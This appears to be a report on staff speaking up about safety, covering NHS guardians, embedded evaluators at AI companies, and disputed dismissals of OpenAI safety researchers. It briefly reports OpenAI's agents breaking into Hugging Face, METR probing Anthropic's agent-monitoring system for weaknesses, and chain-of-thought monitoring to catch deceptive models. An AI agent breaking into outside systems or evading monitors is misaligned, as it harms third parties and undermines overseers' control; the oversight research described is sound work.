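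### Evaluations of the guardians

Much depends on how each employer sets up the guardian role. Patient Safety Learning's *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (2022) summarises a study by Jones and colleagues, who found that NHS trusts, which had received only broad guidance, differed widely in how they implemented and resourced the role. The study's public funder published its own summary, NIHR Evidence's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds*.

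Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, interviewed 51 people, including 38 senior leaders of healthcare organisations. The interviewees recognised that new procedures would not produce openness unless the culture changed too.

The 2025 NHS Staff Survey suggests that this change is incomplete. The National Guardian's Office reports that 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns in general, the figures were 61.5% and 47.6%. The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to its lowest in five years. These results suggest that a confidant can reduce staff's fear of speaking up more easily than their doubt that it will change anything, since guardians can listen to concerns but depend on managers to act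 on them. The results don't show that guardians failed, because nobody knows what the scores would have been without them.

Guardians also haven't made everyone feel heard. In a review published in March 2026, about 60% of temporary workers said they had no voice in the NHS, and some feared losing future shifts if they spoke up. Contractors who test or label data for AI companies may have a similar fear if their next assignment depends on the manager they would criticise.

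### The closure of the National Guardian's Office

The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026. A government-commissioned review by Penny Dash had recommended in July 2025 that healthcare providers take over its responsibilities. Guardians remain, because the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires the role.

NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* explains what replaced the office. NHS England, which leads the health service nationally, now supports guardians, hosts their basic training and collects data. Employers must publish their guardians' names and make sure they are trained, and the Care Quality Commission, the sector's regulator, checks the arrangements at NHS trusts. The public national register and the office's own reviews of speaking up have ended.

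Employers, rather than guardians, now submit the data, and the national collection for 2026/27 no longer covers primary care or independent providers. A fall in next year's total would therefore not show that fewer people had spoken up.

Some people fear that the reform has made guardians less independent. Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts warned NHS England's takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff who want to speak up. Some consultation respondents worried that guardians would hesitate to approach a regulator for advice, while others welcomed its greater authority. NHS England also receives whistleblowing disclosures, and promised to keep its confidential advice to guardians suitably separate from that work. It is too early to know how well this works.

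A guardian who thinks her employer is ignoring a serious concern has to decide how hard to press the people who pay her. Guardians could discuss that problem with an independent office. A lone ombudsperson at an AI company would need similar outside support, such as her own lawyer or colleagues in the profession.

### Substitutes at AI companies

It is unclear whether any frontier AI developer employs an ombudsperson or a guardian. Of the channels OpenAI and Anthropic have published, Anthropic's informal inquiries are the most similar to either role, but they cover only possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. These or other developers may have confidants that they haven't publicised.

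An approachable senior leader can partly fill the gap. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers whose dismissals from OpenAI are in dispute, said he had taken a proposal to a board member and a senior executive. By August 2026, he and others at OpenAI had written that companies should agree not to pursue AI designs that prevent people from reading a model's written reasoning. Unlike an ombudsperson, a leader can change a decision within a day. But the leader may have made the decision herself. She may also have to report any possible lawbreaking she hears about, so employees can't safely assume that their conversations with her are private.

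Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed internal auditors as another contact point for whistleblowers. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett argued that they could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. An engineer who thinks executives are ignoring a weak test could then reach the board through the auditors instead of through those executives.

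Schuett also warned that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to identify ineffective practices. Auditors at an AI company would need to understand how staff test models. They would be less suitable than an ombudsperson for a tentative conversation, because their job is to evaluate problems and report them to the board.

Advisers outside the company avoid the problem of capture. AIWI has offered a service called Third Opinion, which lets people at AI companies anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information. This would help an engineer who wants to know whether a type of test is generally reliable, but it would be less useful if the answer depended on her company's confidential results. A private lawyer can promise stronger confidentiality and explain which disclosures the law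 protects, but may know little about AI models.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works with a company's systems and staff, so they don't need to rely on general descriptions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems to March 2026. An employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

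In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Staff from the two organizations worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both companies then committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive committed to an ongoing arrangement. According to the Wall Street Journal, Anthropic announced a deal in the autumn giving METR staff "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories it considered too likely to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). The Journal also reports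 that OpenAI announced that autumn that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems, and promised further collaborations. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

The excluded subjects matter because some concerns are about model design. Balesni and his colleagues worried that new architectures could make models harder to understand. An Anthropic engineer with the same worry might be unable to explain it fully to METR.

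### Escalation by evaluators

An evaluator who finds a serious problem needs somewhere to take it. Charnock and colleagues recommend three levels:

1. A designated senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings and oversees the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
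3. Particularly serious or unresolved concerns go to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to address them. The researchers expect this level to come later, as embedded assessments mature.

They also want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it intended to adopt.

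This would give evaluators a more direct route to the board than employees have through OpenAI's Integrity Line. The advantage depends on who decides whether a concern is serious or unresolved. If the senior employee decides, he can keep criticism of his own work from reaching the board.

### Whether an assessor can also be a confidant

Embedded evaluators have some of the qualities a worried engineer would look for in a confidant: they understand the technology, they work nearby, and her manager doesn't set their pay. Charnock and colleagues list interviews and messaging channels among the ways evaluators could gather information, so staff would have ordinary reasons to talk to them.

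Evaluators' duties conflict with those of a confidant, however. An ombudsperson normally needs permission before acting on what she hears, while an evaluator's job is to find and report problems. If an engineer describes a dangerous flaw and then asks the evaluator to forget it, the evaluator may still feel obliged to escalate it. Evaluators also keep evidence to support their findings, and they depend on the company's cooperation for continued access.

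An evaluator can sometimes use a tip without exposing its source. Suppose an engineer suggests that the monitoring system overlooks one type of agent behaviour. The evaluator can test ten types, including that one, and report any failure from her own results. Protecting the source is harder when the only evidence is the engineer's account, for example if a manager told three people to ignore the warnings. The evaluator would have to question those three people, and the manager could guess that one of them had talked.

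An evaluator is therefore a good person to tell about a technical problem once the engineer has decided to raise it, but a poor choice while she is still deciding. She also has to know that she is allowed to talk to evaluators. Anthropic has told staff what they can share with METR, whereas Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, said former colleagues at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules for these conversations. These could cover which subjects staff may discuss, when evaluators may name a source, and which findings they must escalate even if the employee objects.

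## What managers do after someone objects

Most concerns, however they are raised, reach a manager who has to decide what to do about them. Colleagues who know about a concern watch how the manager responds and use that to predict how the manager would treat them if they raised one.

| Response | Example | What colleagues may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Act | He orders another week of tests | A doubt can change a decision |
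| Explain a refusal | He shows that the failed result came from a faulty test, and launches on schedule | Someone will examine a doubt even if the answer is no |
| Ignore | He thanks the engineer and never mentions it again | Speaking up is harmless but pointless |
| Reassign | He moves her to another project | Objecting can cost people the work they care about |
| Starve of resources | He turns down her team's requests for computing power | The company puts up with safety work but doesn't value it |
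| Punish | He gives her a weak review | Silence is safer |

Colleagues can also wrongly conclude that a manager moved an engineer because she objected, when he had already planned the move. And if he quietly orders more tests after a private conversation with her, nobody else learns that her objection caused the change.

Explaining a refusal takes little effort, but the explanation has to be specific. "We take safety seriously" gives the engineer nothing to check. If the manager tells her that colleagues repeated the test with a hundred attempts and got the same score, she can ask which version of the model they used.

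### How managers judge people who challenge them

Managers tend to think less of employees who challenge the way things are done. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies:

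- A survey of 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors linked challenging voice to lower performance ratings and supportive voice to higher ones.
- In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals read about an employee who spoke up in one of the two ways. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas.
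- In 51 teams of four undergraduates running an imaginary bookstore chain, challengers again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

The restaurant survey alone couldn't rule out that challengers were worse at their jobs. The first experiment makes that explanation less likely, because participants knew the employee only from what they read. But the participants were judging someone they would never have to work with.

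An engineer at an AI company who asks for a longer testing period than usual is challenging the company's practice. If the safety framework already requires that period and an executive wants to shorten it, she is defending the practice by making the same request. Burris's results suggest that managers would be more receptive to her in the second case, which is one reason for a company to write down its testing rules in detail.

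Employees can speak up often without harming their standing. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* covered 7,578 employees and 335 general managers at a national restaurant chain. Employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. They did worse when their own estimate of how much they spoke up was higher than their manager's. An engineer may believe she has warned her manager three times while he remembers only some complaints about the schedule. A short written summary after each conversation would show both of them whether he had understood.

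### Open managers and close relationships

In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) examined whether employees speak up more to managers who seem open to ideas. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, they surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a restaurant chain, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. In both groups, people who saw their general manager as open reported speaking up more. Among the shift managers, openness still predicted speaking up after the researchers accounted for how much each person had spoken up before, but transformational leadership, a more inspirational style, did not.

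The effects were modest. The leadership measures explained an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the larger group and 2% among the shift managers. Detert and Burris thought openness might matter more where changing jobs is harder, since restaurant staff could take their skills to another restaurant nearby. By that argument, openness might matter more to an employee whose visa depends on the company than to a sought-after AI researcher. Detert and Burris also distinguished managers who announce an open-door policy from those whose behaviour shows that they welcome criticism.

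Managers who are on good terms with their teams can't assume that they will hear about problems. MacMillan et al. (2020) found that employees who had a good relationship with a leader sent less information about threats, though the researchers had expected them to send more. One possible reason is that people don't want to spoil a good relationship with bad news. According to the University of Notre Dame's account of the study, leaders were also no more receptive to warnings from employees they felt close to.

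### A trial of one-to-one meetings

Surveys cannot easily show whether a manager's behaviour causes staff to feel safe. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, tested this with a randomised trial of about 1,000 teams at the pharmaceutical firm Sandoz/Novartis in autumn 2021. They divided the managers into three groups:

1. The "needs" group received emails encouraging weekly one-to-one meetings for six weeks, and a one-page guide to discussing what mattered to each employee, such as career hopes or work-life balance.
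2. The "tasks" group received the same encouragement, but its guide was about removing obstacles to people's work.
3. The control group heard only that the firm was studying meeting habits.

Before and after the trial, employees rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that their team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. The average at the start was about 83. The main analysis covered 508 teams with enough replies, and the table shows how much more each group's score changed than the control group's:

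| Teams | Needs guide | Tasks guide |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.8 points | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lowest third at the start | +4.4 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Middle third | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Highest third | −0.7 (not significant) | −1.2 (not significant) |

The increase of 1.8 points is small, but the interventions took little effort. Managers could ignore the emails, and those in the needs group held only about a quarter more one-to-one meetings. According to the 2025 revision by Castro and colleagues, the interventions worked particularly well for junior leaders and for teams with more men than women.

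The trial did not make employees feel freer to speak their minds in the firm as a whole without fear of negative consequences. The score for this averaged 74 in the control group at the start and barely changed in either treatment group. Better conversations with a team lead might therefore help an engineer admit a mistake to her team without making her more willing to tell an executive that a launch is unwise. The trial also measured opinions but did not track how many problems people raised or what managers did about them.

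Two other field experiments measured different outcomes. In Indian garment factories, Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham randomly chose workers to give anonymous feedback on their jobs and supervisors just after a disappointing pay rise. They reported in 2022 that these workers were less likely to quit or miss work. In 2023, Sule Alan, Gozde Corekcioglu and Matthias Sutter published a trial of a programme to improve the workplace climate at 20 large Turkish corporations. Firms that received the programme lost fewer employees, probably because leaders and their subordinates got on better. Neither result shows that managers heard about more dangers, and a company could keep worried staff by listening politely without changing anything.

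### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

The best-known dispute over resources for safety work concerns a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute, or computing power, was central to the team's plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it on a vast scale.

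Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to that amount. Six people familiar with its work told him that the company's quarterly budgets gave it far less, and that leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

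It is hard to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was so loose. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise could have meant any of these:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
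| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

On the last reading, a team that received 1% in its first year would have been on schedule, and nobody could have proved a breach until 2027. A team leader who complained before then could only have argued that the company was neglecting the work.

After US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI said in the summer of 2024 that it applied to safety efforts across the whole company, not to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the company promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would therefore stretch the original promise.

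The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Public evidence doesn't show whether the refusals were a penalty for his vote or happened because other teams now argued for chips more successfully.

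### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that for the previous few months his team had struggled to get computing power. He urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

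OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn reports that they planned to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. People who care about safety could take either side of this disagreement about research. But their reply did not settle what had happened to the 20%.

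The episode was discouraging for staff who stayed. Leike held a senior post, had a public promise from the company and worked on a subject that OpenAI had called critical to its mission, yet by his own account he could not get what his team needed. Fortune (2024) listed several more researchers who had left by that August, including John Schulman, a co-founder. They may have had different reasons, but their departures also removed people who might have continued the argument inside the company.

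### The closure of later teams

OpenAI broke up two more teams that did related work over the next two years. Miles Brundage led its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person. He left in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and moved the rest of his team to other groups.

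Some of the team's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam, which helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026, made Achiam its chief futurist and gave the other members new jobs. It described the change as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company.

In 2024, Platformer described a similar pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, executives lose interest and cut the funding, and some staff speak out. The company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The Superalignment team's story fits this pattern closely if Kahn's sources are right. The later closures fit it less well, since Brundage chose to leave and there is no public evidence that OpenAI closed either team because its members had objected.

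Merging a safety team into other groups can also give specialists an earlier say in how a model develops, as OpenAI argued when it moved its safety department in July 2026. Such a merger would be easier to judge if the company announced who had taken over each of the old team's questions, and with how much staff time and computing power.

### Penalties that look like ordinary management

As with the Superalignment team's budget, it can be unclear whether an individual employee is being punished for objecting. A missed promotion, fewer meetings or a weaker review can be a punishment, but managers also routinely make these decisions for other reasons.

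Burris's findings make it more troubling that OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes honest feedback and performance management. If managers sincerely come to see employees who challenge them as disloyal and less able, a poor review can be honest and still result from the objection. The manager may not realise that the objection influenced him, in which case asking about his motives won't reveal it.

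OpenAI's policy counts reduced responsibilities as retaliation, so an employee who lost her place in launch reviews could cite it, but she would still have to show that her objection was the reason. Anthropic's published anti-retaliation policy applies to reports of noncompliance, so it may not help someone who objected to a launch that broke no rule.

An example with invented numbers shows why individual cases of retaliation are hard to prove. Suppose 60% of the engineers who apply for promotion at a company succeed, and objectors are as good as their colleagues. Managers secretly block one in five of the objectors who would otherwise have succeeded. Out of 100 objectors who apply, 48 get promoted instead of 60, and 52 do not. Retaliation explains 12 of those 52 rejections, or 23%. Any one of the 52 who blamed retaliation would probably be wrong, even though retaliation was common.

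The pattern is much easier to see across all 100 objectors, because chance alone would rarely reduce promotions from 60 to 48. Among only five, the expected number would fall from three to 2.4, a difference too small to detect. Few AI companies are likely to have 100 known objectors in a year, so they might need to combine several years of records. They would also need to compare objectors with colleagues who had similar earlier reviews, in case the two groups differed in other ways.

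In a single case, earlier records are more useful than the manager's explanation for judging whether he retaliated. If he wrote in March that an engineer was ready for promotion, she objected to a launch in April, and he called her unready in May, he should be able to say what changed. If he had recorded the same weaknesses before she objected, her complaint of retaliation is much weaker. The company can check these records without deciding whether she was right about the launch.

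## Disputed dismissals after dissent

A dismissal is easier to notice than a missed promotion, but the reason for it can be just as hard to establish. The employee may have raised a concern and also broken a rule, and the company usually holds most of the evidence. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they followed the company's working norms, and they suspect it dismissed them for pressing safety concerns.

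### What the researchers were working on

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, to catch models planning to cheat or deceive. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve researchers' ability to do this. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

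At OpenAI, Korbak helped write the safety strategy and studied why the reasoning of the company's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for unintended behaviour. Wang helped lead the programme that prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers' letter to the company's safety bodies, credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which the cross-company staff statement of July 2026 popularised.

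That summer, workers at several AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal, which he took to a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

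Korbak was in a separate argument over how much outsiders should see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR investigate and made Korbak the main technical contact. Mia Glaese, who oversees safety at OpenAI, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

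The three also spoke out publicly. While still at OpenAI, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang warned about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

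The company's security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

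Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any with anyone outside OpenAI. They argue that they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since someone with the same goal might have hoped publicity would help.

Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Deleted messages can't show whether the researchers committed misconduct. A company with secrets to protect has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders.

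An employee's personal phone may also hold messages to her lawyer or to a regulator. Staff who hear about phone inspections may become more reluctant to contact either, even if the investigators looked only at chats with Greenblatt.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

The three say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Each of them reports hearing something different:

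- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
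- **Wang** says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

According to Wang, the executive had given her access to the executive's email to help with recruiting, and their messages appeared together in one inbox. She says she asked the company to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but the IT department didn't. She also says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. Its objection may therefore be to how Wang used it, but the company has not explained this publicly.

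OpenAI has described its grounds for the dismissals only in general terms. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

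| Subject | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What neither has made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contact | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR | Whether he and Balesni broke the rules for such contact | What information OpenAI thinks they shared, with whom and when |
| Signal | Some of the researchers used it with disappearing messages | Whether this was misconduct or sensible security | Whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs |
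| Executive's email | Wang had access to the inbox | Whether her use of it justified dismissal | Which messages OpenAI objects to her opening, and why |
| Motive | The three had raised safety concerns | Whether those concerns contributed to the dismissals | Who made the decision, and on what evidence |

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and published it on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals.

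The letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a "board-level memo". They wrote that the company never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it. If investigators did rely on that allegation, they skipped the basic step of asking about it. An employee may be able to explain a suspicious document quickly, for example by showing that her manager asked her to send it.

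A research leader had already told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. According to Newsbeast's *«Καμπανάκι» από πρώην ερευνητές της OpenAI*, AFP saw extracts that did not specify the alleged misconduct. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's public reply of 9 October, which said the company had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also promised to remain very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

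The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have evidence that it never showed the researchers, in which case they could be sincerely describing everything they know. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the researchers about the additional breach.

### Fear among colleagues and the November agreements

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would not dare tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both statements come from people in dispute with the company. Independent evidence is hard to get because current employees said almost nothing publicly in the first days. They may have been afraid, but may also have followed legal advice or thought the dismissals were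 fair.

The critics who spoke most openly had already left OpenAI. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, said the dismissals would discourage dissent and make embedded evaluators less effective. David Robinson, who resigned around the same time, accused the company of assessing and managing risks inadequately.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can discuss the work with the researchers and engineers responsible for it, but thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have no access to Slack and face limits on whom they may talk to. The three dismissed researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access.

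Apollo may not publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered her team to ignore warnings. If the order was never written down, OpenAI can keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may disclose that the company declined. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as findings and may help to hide who talked, but it also makes a spoken warning less useful.

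These terms govern the assessors' work. It is unclear whether OpenAI has given its own staff equally clear rules about what they may tell outsiders, which is what the letter asked for.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

The best-known earlier dispute of this kind began in late 2020 at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. A manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru listed conditions for doing so and wrote that she would discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet them. She also emailed a group of colleagues, criticising the company's diversity efforts and urging them to stop writing documents about the subject.

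Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said the paper had ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks.

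Gebru's colleagues challenged the second reason with data suggesting that staff often submitted papers at very short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews. If they were right, Google had enforced a rule against Gebru that it usually ignored. But her ultimatum and her email to colleagues were also unusual, and the data could not show how Google would have responded if someone else had done the same.

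Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its systems, and Axios reported that she had used software to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her in February, accusing her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because someone gathering evidence of mistreatment may break a security rule to do it.

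### Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that the company needed better protection against espionage, particularly by China. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so.

OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to a report by The Information relayed in Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time. He also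 said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of his security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

His account resembles the one Balesni gave in October 2026. Each man took a concern to at least one director, shared a document outside the company after taking care to leave out sensitive material, and believed that OpenAI's norms allowed this. However, Aschenbrenner sent outsiders a separate document, not the memo he had given the board, whereas Balesni shared a version of the proposal he had raised internally. The similarities could reflect a habit of punishing dissent, but OpenAI could reply that its safety researchers often talk to outsiders and sometimes misjudge what is confidential. Two cases are too few to choose between these explanations.

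### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the dismissal came within weeks of her objection and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision was unrelated to anything she had raised.

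This allegation is harder to check than a claim about a leaked file, because the evidence may be mainly colleagues' memories, and publishing it could identify the person who complained. OpenAI would have been obliged to take a genuine complaint of discrimination seriously, even if the timing was inconvenient. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, argue that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove and that this in itself sends a message to remaining staff.

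### How to recognise a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. A dismissal may be pretextual even if the employee broke a rule, because a company may punish a critic for something it forgives in others. It is therefore useful to compare the critic's treatment with that of a colleague who did the same thing but had never objected to anything. Investigators may also have honestly reached the wrong conclusion. Balesni said part of him wished that a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep explained his dismissal.

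A dismissal soon after a single objection is suspicious, as it was with Gebru's paper and the executive's opposition to adult mode. Timing is much weaker evidence when the person objects often. If a researcher raises a concern every two weeks, any dismissal will follow one within two weeks, whatever caused it. Korbak says he had been raising concerns for months. The leak in September could also explain, without retaliation, why OpenAI acted when it did.

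Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Altman endorsed employee-like access for evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI signed a White House accord on outside assessment on 29 September, and the dismissals followed two days later. The dismissals look inconsistent with these steps, but a company about to give outsiders access might also enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly.

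Comparing how the company treated similar breaches would be the most revealing test of a disputed dismissal. Suppose 40 employees talk to outside safety groups, 30 of them use disappearing messages, and 10 of the 40 are known critics. If the critics use such messages at the same rate as the others, a company that inspects only the critics' phones will find them on seven or eight. It can then dismiss those critics for a real breach that most of the 40 also committed.

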